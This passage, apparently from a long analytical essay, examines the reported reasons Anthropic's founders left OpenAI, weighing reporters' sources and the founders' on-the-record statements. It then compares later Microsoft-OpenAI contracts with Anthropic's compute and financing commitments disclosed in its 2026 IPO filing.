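Hagey reports different terms. When Altman came to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, Amodei said that he would accept nothing less than reporting directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. He could easily have made all these demands, but a demand for the power to stop releases suggests concern about the safety of products, while a refusal to work with Brockman suggests an objection to Brockman himself. Together, the demands would have made Amodei nearly independent of the chief executive.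 According to QbitAI, some of OpenAI's managers suspected him of using safety to gain control over decisions. A former colleague told Roose that Amodei would end arguments by saying that something was the morally right thing to do, which infuriated people outside the safety group.

His list of conditions may not show what he would have settled for. Long writes that he knew Altman would probably refuse the safety veto and hoped that asking for it would force a compromise. By then he and his six future co-founders had a secret channel called "BATNA" on Slack, the workplace chat service. The name stands for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement," a business-school term for what a negotiator will do if talks fail.

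### Wanting the computers and rejecting the contract

Critics question the sincerity of researchers who needed Microsoft's computers for their own work and later complained about Microsoft's terms. Long reports that some OpenAI employees privately describe the Amodeis as power-hungry and hypocritical because they warn about AI while speeding up its development.

Amodei could want Microsoft's computers and still object to what the company received in return. Hao describes his view as "accelerating AI development while throttling AI adoption." Development takes place inside a laboratory, where a researcher who wants to know how a very large model misbehaves needs the computers to train one first. Adoption begins when customers get access. Microsoft supplied what Amodei needed for development, and in return acquired a commercial interest in adoption and a vote over OpenAI's future.

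Amodei's belief in scale, which had led him to ask for 10,000 GPUs, also made the merger veto more important to him and gave him a reason to object to it. Someone who thought AGI was fifty years away could sign the 2019 contract without worrying, because OpenAI would probably never need to step aside for a rival while Microsoft held its stake. Amodei gave scaling roughly even odds of producing extremely powerful AI. If he was right, a rival might come within two years of AGI during the life of the contract, and OpenAI might have to keep its promise to help it.

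He also did not object to commerce on principle. In his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a long memo describing two types of AI company. "Market" companies, such as OpenAI, expected to improve the world by building and selling products. "Public-good" companies would do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. According to Hagey, he thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market, but she does not explain whether the percentages referred to staff, money, computing or something else.

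It is unclear whether Amodei could have had the computers on better terms. Nadella has said that other investors passed on OpenAI, and if that is true, holding out for an exception to the veto might have meant doing without the computers. Amodei also stayed for about a year and a half after the deal. In November 2019, four months after the announcement, Altman told the board that Amodei had asked for and would receive a promotion to vice president of research. He would report directly to Altman and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. Amodei's objections may still have been sincere, since he may have thought he could do more good from inside, but his decision to stay and seek a promotion suggests that he found the terms bearable in 2019.

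Amodei had liked an earlier fundraising proposal much less. In late 2017, as Musk was withdrawing, OpenAI's leaders discussed raising money from governments. Hagey traces the idea to a presentation by an ethics and policy adviser Amodei had hired, who suggested that OpenAI could coordinate AI companies and eventually help set up an international regime for advanced AI. Brockman saw this as a way to raise money by selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China. Roose's five sources attribute the plan to Brockman and Sutskever, who imagined auctioning rights to the future technology to governments. They reasoned that governments would eventually take AGI away from private companies, so OpenAI might as well be paid for it. Amodei wrote to them in December 2017 that the plan would worsen an arms race and could lead to human rights atrocities. OpenAI's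 spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but never considered selling AGI to any country.

English-language coverage such as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026) led with this plan rather than the Microsoft contract. According to both Chinese summaries, OpenAI shelved the plan when Microsoft invested. If so, Amodei had a reason to welcome Microsoft, a private American company that mainly wanted to sell cloud services. But Hagey writes that people at OpenAI discussed the idea only briefly, which would mean they had dropped it long before July 2019.

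There is little evidence that the group pushed for the Microsoft deal or directly helped to win it. Amodei's 2017 internal essay on compute steered OpenAI toward ever larger models. He argued over one term of the contract, but neither summary of Roose's article mentions him opposing the investment itself. Both facts suggest he accepted that OpenAI needed a partner of Microsoft's size. Neither summary mentions him or his colleagues lobbying for Microsoft in particular or presenting OpenAI's work to its executives, and no named witness in these reports describes them doing so. They certainly helped indirectly. Nadella and Scott invested partly because they found OpenAI's language models promising, and Amodei's team had launched GPT-2 five months before the deal.

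### Many interviews, few witnesses

Hao reports more than 90 interviews and Roose more than 150, but the two totals can't be added together. Only around 100 people worked at OpenAI's new company in March 2019, and far fewer could have known the terms of a contract still under negotiation, so reporters looking for those people probably often found the same ones. Altman and Amodei may have been the only direct witnesses to the exchange over Amodei's condition. Everyone else would have heard about it from one of them, so even 150 interviews with such people would mainly show how widely the two men's accounts had spread.

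The insiders also have reasons to slant their accounts. Many of Amodei's old allies now work at Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI for customers and staff, and both companies have been preparing to sell shares to the public. Hagey reports that Anthropic internally calls its brand strategy the "healthy alternative." The story that its founders left over safety is worth money to the company, while OpenAI's people gain if the public believes they left over titles and credit. News sites then repeat whichever version is newest. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach* takes its account of the rivalry from Hagey, so it isn't independent evidence.

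The terms of the group's departure may help explain the anonymity. When the group left, its lawyers and OpenAI's negotiated a settlement that both sides called "the divorce." The founders could take certain internal research documents and recruit OpenAI's employees for a few weeks, after which they had to stop recruiting them for a year. Both sides also promised not to disparage each other in public, according to Long. Someone bound by that promise could hardly put his name to an accusation that Altman had lied, but he might make it anonymously.

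A few details deserve more trust because they reflect badly on the side they probably came from. Amodei's allies would gain nothing by revealing that he made a demand expecting Altman to refuse it. They also wouldn't gain from Hagey's story that Amodei mortified Radford, who had done the early work on OpenAI's language models, by announcing at a staff meeting that Radford didn't want to work with Brockman. Roose and Hagey also cite emails from 2017 and 2019, which don't depend on memory.

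The same caution applies to Amodei's own records. The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation of Altman drew on more than 100 interviews and years of Amodei's private notes, according to the Generative AI Newsletter's *The New Yorker just dropped a bomb on Sam Altman*. Notes from the time are better evidence than recollections, especially on dates and wording. But if several reporters learned of the same conversation from those notes, or from people Amodei had told about it, their articles agree because they share a source, and Altman's side is still missing.

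## What the people involved have said on the record

The departing group's leaders have also explained in on-the-record interviews why they left. In the best known of these, Dario Amodei flatly denied that they left because of Microsoft.

### "False," and then "although"

Amodei made the denial in November 2024 in an interview with Lex Fridman, a researcher and podcast host. Fridman asked only why he had decided to leave OpenAI. Amodei brought up Microsoft himself as an example of the misinformation in circulation, according to the podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*: "People say we left because we didn't like the deal with Microsoft. False." He immediately qualified this, saying there had been many questions "about exactly how we do the deal."

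He also denied that the group left because it disliked commercialization. They had built GPT-3, the model that OpenAI sold, and he had been involved in selling it. He wanted a company to build and sell models cautiously and honestly enough for people to trust it, and to treat safety as more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting." He would not say who had treated it that way, telling Fridman, "I don't want to talk about anyone else's vision." He thought it more productive to leave with people you trust and run "a clean experiment" than to keep arguing with a boss.

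Amodei told Fridman that dislike of the deal was not the reason he left. He did not say that he had liked the deal, or that anyone had settled the questions about it to his satisfaction. Everything he told Fridman could be true even if he had asked for an exception to Microsoft's merger veto and failed to get it.

His remark about the many questions has some outside support. The technology news site The Information published a long profile of him in 2026, which appeared in Chinese as Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). The profile reports that before OpenAI began training GPT-3, Amodei's safety team worried that the model might reach AGI, and this held up Microsoft's $1 billion for months. The fear looks exaggerated in hindsight, but it mattered to the contract because Microsoft's license was supposed to cover only technology short of AGI. If the report is right, the group had enough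 influence to delay the deal, and stayed after it went through.

Amodei's denial about commercialization is harder to reconcile with the reporting. Long writes that Amodei resented the decision to commercialize OpenAI and saw it as a betrayal of the founding promise to work free of financial pressure. Perhaps he objected to how OpenAI commercialized, which is roughly what he told Fridman. Long's blunter account fits poorly with the fact that Amodei helped sell GPT-3.

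### A plainer accusation

Amodei had earlier given a milder explanation. After an interview in July 2023, Fortune (2023) summarized his reason for leaving OpenAI as wanting to build a more trusted model.

In 2025, Dario Amodei told the newsletter Big Technology that the leaders of a company "have to be trustworthy people," and that anyone who works for a dishonest or insincere leader is "just contributing to something bad." He had led the GPT-3 project, which received 50 to 60% of OpenAI's computing power, but other people decided when to release models, how to deploy them and how to present the company to outsiders. "Many of those things," he said, "are not things that you control just by training the models." The terms of a contract with Microsoft would seem to be among those things, though he did not mention them.

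Amodei went further in June 2026, when Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him what had really happened. In the transcript, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he says that the two sides had valid disagreements about safety, but that this "alone is not sufficient to leave," and that people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He says it becomes very hard to stay when you feel that people are not honest and that their values are not what they claim, and when you see "disturbing patterns of behavior." He adds that there was no point in arguing with someone whose vision you did not share and whom you did not trust. He does not name Altman or Microsoft in this answer.

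In 2026 Amodei did not repeat his 2024 concession that someone who thinks his colleagues are dishonest might be mistaken. Anthropic and OpenAI had clashed repeatedly since then. Earlier in 2026, according to Hagey's article in To Vima, he had written to colleagues that OpenAI was "mendacious" and that he had often seen such behavior from Altman. His harsher tone may therefore owe as much to the quarrels of 2026 as to memories of 2020. The substance changed less, because he had already told Fridman he was looking for honesty and trust.

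Amodei came closest to describing mission drift when Chang asked about Anthropic's decision to sell mainly to businesses. He said he had learned at other companies that a business model can conflict with a company's values, and then "either you betray your own values or you become irrelevant." His examples were social media and AI video, where companies earn more by keeping people hooked. His answer was about the danger of having the wrong customers, and it did not mention dependence on a supplier of computing power.

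### The other founders and OpenAI

Daniela Amodei gave a friendlier account in March 2022, which Matuschak quotes in *Anthropic AI*, a page of notes on the company's early history. She said Anthropic's founders wanted to get their group together for a "focused kind of research bet" on AI systems that people could steer, interpret and rely on, and she made no complaint about OpenAI.

Matuschak also quotes an early press report that cited two people familiar with the split. By their account, the split "followed differences over the group's direction" after OpenAI took Microsoft's $1 billion. This report is probably one source of the story that Amodei was denying. It describes a disagreement about OpenAI's direction after the investment and leaves open whether the contract itself was the problem.

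Jack Clark gave a practical reason for leaving, telling Big Technology that the group spent half its time trying to win other people over to its views and only half working. He did not say what the arguments were about. His description fits a long run of disputes better than a single contract that OpenAI had signed well over a year earlier.

In response, an OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter that the company's decisions on "partnerships, model releases, and funding" had become standard across the industry, "including at Anthropic." These examples suggest that OpenAI saw its partnerships and funding as part of the complaint. But this defense of its policies doesn't answer Amodei's accusation, which was about honesty.

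In June 2026, both companies declined to comment to Reuters on the rivalry between their chief executives. Reuters reported, in an article that ran in Daily Sabah, that many OpenAI employees had seen the departure as a rebuke of Altman's approach.

In a peer review written around March 2020, Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic procedures to get her way, To Vima reports. Altman read the review beforehand and called it "tough but fair." She rebutted it point by point, and the argument grew so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw the review. Hagey describes the fight as being about power inside the office, with no connection to Microsoft.

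### What a promise of silence can explain

If Long is right that both sides promised not to disparage each other, the people who left may not have been free to say everything they thought. QbitAI, summarizing the same Atlantic article, lists public criticism among the subjects they negotiated but does not say what they agreed.

In a statement about the exit agreements Anthropic gave its own employees, McCandlish, one of the company's founders, wrote that it would continue to honor its non-disparagement obligations, "e.g. from mutual agreements." He did not name OpenAI, and he may have meant agreements with Anthropic's former staff. A pact with OpenAI is therefore likely but unconfirmed, and its wording and duration are unknown.

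OpenAI's standard exit agreement at one time was very broad. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes clauses under which departing employees had to keep the terms secret forever and promise not to interfere with OpenAI's relations with "suppliers, vendors or investors." Microsoft was both a supplier and an investor. Under wording like that, a former employee would run a greater risk by attacking the Microsoft contract than by making a general remark about honesty. Amodei's group negotiated its own settlement through lawyers, however, and may have accepted nothing of the sort. (OpenAI released most former employees from their non-disparagement promises in 2024, but not those whose promises were mutual.)

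A non-disparagement pact could easily explain why Amodei refused to discuss "anyone else's vision" in 2024. It is a much weaker explanation for why he said "False," because such a pact would require only silence. Fridman had not asked about Microsoft, so Amodei could have left the subject alone.

A non-disparagement pact also doesn't explain much about the Bloomberg interview, in which Amodei accused former colleagues of dishonesty, which is disparagement in any ordinary sense. The promise may have expired by then, its wording may have been narrow, or Amodei may have judged that OpenAI would not sue. If he felt free to make that accusation, he could probably have mentioned the Microsoft negotiation too.

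Anthropic's business interests are a simpler explanation for why Amodei left Microsoft out. By mid-2025 the company had raised $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google, and in the 2026 interview Chang named Microsoft among its biggest backers. It would be awkward for Amodei to say that he had left OpenAI because it took a cloud company's money. Saying that he left because its leaders were dishonest doesn't hurt Anthropic, and it damages a competitor. Anthropic had also filed confidentially for an IPO on June 1, about two weeks before Bloomberg released the interview, and OpenAI had done the same a week later.

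This kind of bias need not be deliberate. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026) describes an open letter that a researcher who had recently left Anthropic wrote to his former colleagues in December 2026. He feared that the company had an institutional incentive to be pessimistic about its competitors' intentions, especially Altman's. He argued that Anthropic keeps building more powerful models largely because it does not trust anyone else to be in the lead. He accepted that its distrust of OpenAI had historical reasons. But people who have spent years in a company with that outlook may remember 2019 as worse than it seemed to them at the time.

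Ordinary forgetting also affects these accounts. Amodei told Fridman he thought he had been vice president of research for a couple of years, but Altman's email to the board about that promotion dates from November 2019, thirteen months before Amodei left.

### Cause, symptom or side issue

Readers can use the statements to test whether the deal caused the departure, was one of several reasons to distrust OpenAI's leaders, or was irrelevant.

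| Statement | Deal was the cause | Deal was one reason for distrust | Deal was irrelevant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two unnamed people, early press report | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| Daniela Amodei, 2022: a focused research bet | Little support | Little support | Fits |
| Dario Amodei, 2024: "False" | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Dario Amodei, 2024: many questions about how to do the deal | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
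| Clark, 2025: half their time went on persuasion | Little support | Fits | Fits, if they argued about other things |
| Dario Amodei, 2026: a pattern of dishonesty | Does not fit | Fits | Fits, if the pattern lay elsewhere |

The timing suggests that the deal was not the main cause of Amodei's departure. He had already considered quitting in 2017 over the idea of selling AGI to governments, and he stayed for seventeen months after the July 2019 deal. In the November 2019 email, Altman also told the board that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on." The wording is Altman's, but it seems to describe a truce between two people who still expected to work together.

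The GPT-3 license came in September 2020, about three months before the departure and much closer to it than the 2019 investment. The license can't have started the quarrel, because relations among Altman's executives were already very tense in March 2020, when he asked them to review one another. It could still have confirmed a decision that the group was close to making.

Amodei could have objected strongly to the Microsoft deal and still waited to leave, so his decision to stay after July 2019 is weaker evidence that he accepted the deal than it seems. OpenAI didn't publish the GPT-3 paper until May 2020. If he had resigned over the contract, he would have given up the project he most wanted to finish, along with more than half of OpenAI's computing power.

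To call the deal irrelevant, one has to ignore the second half of Amodei's own answer to Fridman. The merger veto also touched something he cared about personally. Hagey reports that he was annoyed when Brockman discussed the Charter on a podcast, because Brockman had contributed less to it than he had. Someone who had helped to write that document would hardly treat an investor's power to block a merger as a detail. (A merger did briefly come up. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, directors spoke to Amodei about combining the two companies under his leadership, according to Daily Sabah. They moved on too quickly for Microsoft's veto to matter.)

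The remaining reading, that the deal was one of several reasons to distrust OpenAI's leaders, fits best, but almost any grievance could be made to fit a "pattern." Neither Amodei nor Clark cited the Microsoft negotiation as an example of dishonesty in these interviews. That connection comes from Hao's and Roose's reporting, and the interviews are consistent with it but don't confirm it.

The first two readings differ most over whether the group would have stayed at OpenAI if Microsoft had given up its veto in 2019. If the contract was why they left, they might have stayed. According to Amodei's 2026 account, giving up the veto would not have been enough, because he would still have been working for people he did not trust.

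## What later contracts show, at OpenAI and at Anthropic

The researchers' reported objections to the 2019 agreement were partly predictions. The researchers feared that Microsoft might release a model OpenAI wanted to hold back, that it might use its approval rights to block a merger, and that OpenAI would come to set its priorities according to its need for revenue. Microsoft and OpenAI have signed at least five more agreements since then, and Musk's lawsuit exposed some of the bargaining behind them, so outsiders can now check those predictions. The researchers have also had to buy computing power for their own company, Anthropic.

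### Investment tied to revenue

In February 2021, about two months after the group left, Altman was negotiating a second investment from Microsoft. He emailed Microsoft's team that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and that he wanted to "make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can," according to court filings reported by GeekWire. The companies closed the deal, for up to $2 billion, in March but did not disclose it until January 2023. Until then, anyone judging OpenAI's independence by the $1 billion from 2019 was counting perhaps a third of Microsoft's investment.

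The email fits Amodei's view of Altman as someone who gave too much away to close a deal. But it doesn't show which terms Altman was willing to drop, and a founder asking for $2 billion is likely to sound eager.

The next investment apparently came with a revenue target. Mira Murati, who then ran OpenAI's applied AI and partnerships, wrote in her notes that the goal people cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott wanted OpenAI to reach it before Microsoft invested as much as $10 billion more. Murati testified that Altman had called the goal important for continued funding from Microsoft. OpenAI expanded its sales operation and its business with corporate customers.

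The target was 1% of the proposed investment, so Microsoft hardly needed the revenue and presumably wanted proof that customers would pay. The evidence that Microsoft set the condition is secondhand. Murati heard it from Altman, who had been urging staff to commercialize since 2019 and may have found a demanding investor useful. Her notes are better evidence of what employees believed they were working toward than of what Microsoft required.

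Microsoft invested the $10 billion in January 2023, two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. That month Altman texted Nadella to ask whether he had "any preference" about when OpenAI should start charging for the chatbot. Nadella replied that sooner was best, and OpenAI began selling a $20 subscription on February 1. Nadella wasn't pushing very hard, since Altman already hoped to charge by the end of January. OpenAI was so short of computers that it had turned away 50 million people.

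Commercial pressure on OpenAI's priorities is therefore well documented, though these filings don't show that it harmed safety. Amodei warned in 2019 that this pressure could override OpenAI's progress on safety, but GeekWire's account of the exhibits includes no case of OpenAI dropping a safety project or cutting a test short to reach the revenue target.

### Influence without a vote

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman. It chose Murati, by then chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. She phoned Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Microsoft had no seat on the board and no say in the decision.

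By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft estimated that matching the pay and unvested shares of OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, roughly twice what it had committed to OpenAI since 2019. On Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire them. He later testified that this was not his preferred outcome, but that having the staff "go to our competition" would have been worse.

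The offer made it much easier for employees to threaten to resign, because they would have had jobs at Microsoft, which already owned the computers they used and held a license to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's board could have kept the nonprofit but lost nearly everyone who worked for it.

On Tuesday Altman texted with Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, about candidates for a new board. Nadella turned down one name, and Scott answered another suggestion with "Strong strong no." GeekWire called this "something closer to a shadow veto." But Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board even though Smith thought it "too risky" to let Altman's future depend on him.

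Amodei had reportedly focused on Microsoft's contractual power over mergers, but an exception to that power would not have affected the money, computers and job offers that gave Microsoft its influence in this crisis.

### What Microsoft's consent cost

No one has reported Microsoft blocking a merger. OpenAI has never publicly tried to merge with a rival under its Charter, so this fear remains untested. But the approval rights that would have covered a merger mattered when OpenAI wanted to change its structure.

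In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it planned to replace its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. Microsoft had to agree, so the two companies signed a memorandum on September 11, 2025, that gave them 45 days to settle the terms. OpenAI announced the result on October 28 and said that Microsoft supported the change (OpenAI, 2025).

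Microsoft ended up with roughly 27% of the new company, worth about $135 billion, or around ten times what it had committed. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Until OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft would also keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and remain the only cloud through which OpenAI sold API access.

OpenAI also won concessions. Microsoft had already given up being OpenAI's exclusive computing supplier in January 2025, and in October it gave up its right of first refusal, which had required OpenAI to offer it new computing contracts before going elsewhere. OpenAI could now also develop some products with other companies and release open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) that met certain capability criteria.

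Microsoft already had a large claim on OpenAI's profits, and any conversion would have had to turn that claim into shares, so its approval rights explain at most part of its $135 billion stake. The public terms don't show how much smaller the stake would have been without those rights. Still, OpenAI settled the question of Microsoft's consent together with stock, cloud spending and intellectual property, and a merger might have involved similar talks.

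### Models that OpenAI might want to hold back

In the closest known case to a release that OpenAI could not stop, Microsoft bypassed a safety review. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without approval from the companies' joint safety board. Microsoft first denied this, then acknowledged that small tests had used an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

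This is part of what the researchers had feared, since a partner with access to a model tested it on the public before the safety reviewers had seen it. But the test was limited, and there is no evidence that OpenAI had decided to withhold the model. No public record shows Microsoft launching a model despite OpenAI's refusal.

OpenAI's own managers could also get around its safeguards. Two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that they had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch and learned of it from screenshots on social media. Altman defended the launch by saying that the chatbot was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing such a product for months. Toner thought the company's processes for decisions affecting its mission were "inadequate." Microsoft had no part in that failure, and a better contract with Microsoft would not have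 prevented it.

OpenAI's contractual ability to keep a model from Microsoft has weakened. In 2019 Brockman said that OpenAI could license any particular invention but didn't have to. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. It also has rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which the companies say include "models intended for internal deployment or research only." Microsoft's rights therefore seem to cover a model that OpenAI built and never sold.

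The right to use technology may not include the right to sell it, and the full contract may let OpenAI delay a handover on safety grounds. The companies mentioned "appropriate safety guardrails" only for models built after AGI and did not explain what the guardrails would be. Even so, these terms are much closer to what the researchers feared than the one-year license to a single model that Gonzalez Rogers described in the 2019 contract.

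### The end of exclusivity and of the AGI provision

The 2019 agreement was supposed to keep Microsoft from obtaining AGI itself, but that protection changed several times. According to investor documents obtained by The Information and quoted by Willison, the companies agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under that definition, a system that outperformed people at most economically valuable work would not have counted as AGI unless it could also generate that much profit.

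In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that a panel of independent experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also made a declaration less important by extending Microsoft's rights to models built after it. A declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to research methods.

Microsoft's exclusivity with OpenAI broke down over a February 2026 deal in which OpenAI agreed to sell its AI to businesses through Amazon's cloud. OpenAI also planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyzes Microsoft. The Information reported that OpenAI thought its contract with Microsoft allowed the sales arrangement, but Microsoft disagreed. Nadella and Altman met several times, and Microsoft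 did not sue.

They settled the matter on April 27. It was at least the third revision of the partnership since the start of 2025, by the count in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). In the companies' joint statement, OpenAI (2026) listed these terms:

- Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive.
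- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. Azure remains its "primary" cloud, and new products generally appear there first.
- OpenAI goes on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total limit. Microsoft stops paying a share to OpenAI.
- OpenAI owes these payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress."

*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the revenue share at 20%. Neither company published the limit.

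The companies did not mention AGI in the statement, but Willison and Directions on Microsoft both take the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI provision is gone. They are almost certainly right about the revenue share, and the provision can no longer affect Microsoft's exclusive right, which has already ended. But the companies did not say whether a declaration of AGI would still cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods before 2030, so a small part of the provision may survive.

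OpenAI thus ended its dependence on a single cloud about seven years after accepting it, when a competing cloud company was ready to invest fifty times what Microsoft had invested in 2019. It still owes Microsoft a share of its revenue and $250 billion of business.

### How Anthropic pays for its computers

Anthropic's founders did not tie themselves to one supplier. Amazon first invested in 2023, according to Fortune (2026), and Google's financing dates from the same period. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it would invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic disclosed much more about these deals on October 26, 2026, in its Form S-1, the registration statement a company must file before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic went public on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

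Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Of this, $8 billion went into convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and $10 billion into non-voting shares. Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares under a March 2026 agreement, on top of the $3 billion it had invested by mid-2025.

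Amazon and Google have both promised Anthropic more money under certain conditions. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out these conditions from the filing. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Google will provide up to $20 billion through 2030, partly depending on whether Anthropic meets targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months. Google can delay the payments tied to those targets if Anthropic misses them, though Anthropic says it has exceeded them in the past.

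Anthropic has promised to spend far more with its suppliers than they have invested in it. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that, in an amended filing of November 2, the company committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by 2033. It must pay these minimums even if it doesn't use the machines. It can cancel only if a supplier seriously breaches the contract or, with Microsoft, for capacity that is never delivered. The Google minimum had risen by almost $7 billion since the first filing a week earlier.

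These three contracts total $276.2 billion, about 31% of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing and infrastructure. Anthropic also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, reaching about $3.1 billion a month. From early 2027, either side can cancel that agreement on 90 days' notice.

Suppliers get very little formal power in return. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that "strategic business partners" hold most of the company's Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters through a special share. Anthropic's agreements limit Amazon to 12% of the company and Google to 14.99%, although Zinner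 notes that each investor can waive its own limit. These limits may suit the investors as much as Anthropic.

| | OpenAI and Microsoft, 2019 | Anthropic and its suppliers, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who supplies the computing | Azure, exclusively | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and others |
| What suppliers invested | $1 billion, with an option on $1 billion more | Amazon $18 billion, Google at least $13 billion, Microsoft up to $5 billion |
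| What suppliers may add | Included above | Up to $35 billion from Amazon and Google, on conditions |
| What the laboratory must spend | No minimum announced | At least $276.2 billion with the three clouds |
| Rights to models | An exclusive license to one model for a year | Clouds resell Anthropic's models; no exclusive license known |
| Investors' votes | 85% of the limited partners' votes, enough to block a merger | None attached to the suppliers' Class N shares |
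| Board | Right to one seat, not used | No vote on directors through Class N shares |

### An answer to the old objection

On a generous reading, the terms in the right-hand column are what Amodei reportedly asked for in 2019. Anthropic's suppliers can't use their shares to block a merger, and they would gain little by buying ordinary shares, because the founders would still hold 50.1% of the general vote.

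Having several suppliers also gives Anthropic alternatives if it loses one. If Microsoft had cut OpenAI off in 2020, OpenAI would have lost the machine it trained on, with no other contract to fall back on. Google's minimum is the largest of Anthropic's three cloud commitments and is about 14% of everything Anthropic has signed for. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thought Anthropic had more room for error than a smaller laboratory because it had "deliberately diversified" its computing.

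However, Anthropic's suppliers are less diverse than they appear. Anthropic has also agreed to buy $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity on Google's own chips between 2028 and 2031, a commitment it leaves out of its table. Google will supply some of this capacity and other companies the rest. If Google supplied all of it, its share of the total could reach about a quarter. A shortage of Google's chips could also affect several of Anthropic's suppliers at once.

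Shares without votes do not rule out a veto either. Microsoft's veto in 2019 came from a partnership agreement that listed the major decisions it covered, and a supplier could write a similar list into a loan or a cloud contract. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, but that large parts of its commercial agreements are blacked out. Reporters do not appear to have found a supplier's veto over mergers in the filed agreements. OpenAI's staff and the public did not know about Microsoft's veto at first either, but Anthropic, unlike OpenAI in 2019, has to disclose important contracts to investors and can be sued for misleading them.

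### A dependence as deep

The less generous reading starts with Anthropic's expenses. The company spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of its revenue. It must pay $69.8 billion of its commitments in the twelve months after September. A year of revenue at the third-quarter rate would be about $68 billion, so even with no other expenses, Anthropic would need to increase its revenue or draw on its savings.

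It has large savings. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale. Anthropic is in no immediate danger, but its customers can leave far more easily than it can. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many can stop with little or no notice. Anthropic warned investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. (Companies list every conceivable danger in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the tone of such warnings counts for little. The payment terms count for more.)

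This resembles the commercial pressure that Murati described, but Anthropic's revenue targets are part of a written agreement with Google. The public version omits the figures. Amazon's milestones work differently but create similar pressure, since Anthropic has to expand its computing capacity to receive the money. If Anthropic sold less one year because it judged a model unsafe, its investment could therefore be delayed too.

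Anthropic also sells through its suppliers. Cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 11% of its revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026, EconoTimes reported. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) puts the 2025 share at 47%, all through Amazon and Google. Both companies also build competing AI models. Amazon could put pressure on Anthropic as a supplier, reseller, shareholder and lender without needing a vote.

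Amazon and Broadcom both extend credit to Anthropic on unusual terms. Amazon still holds $6.2 billion of interest-free loans that it could not turn into shares without going over its 12% limit. When the loans fall due, Amazon can recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. Broadcom, which leases equipment to Anthropic, will accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes that normally carry 9% interest. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of rent left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion.

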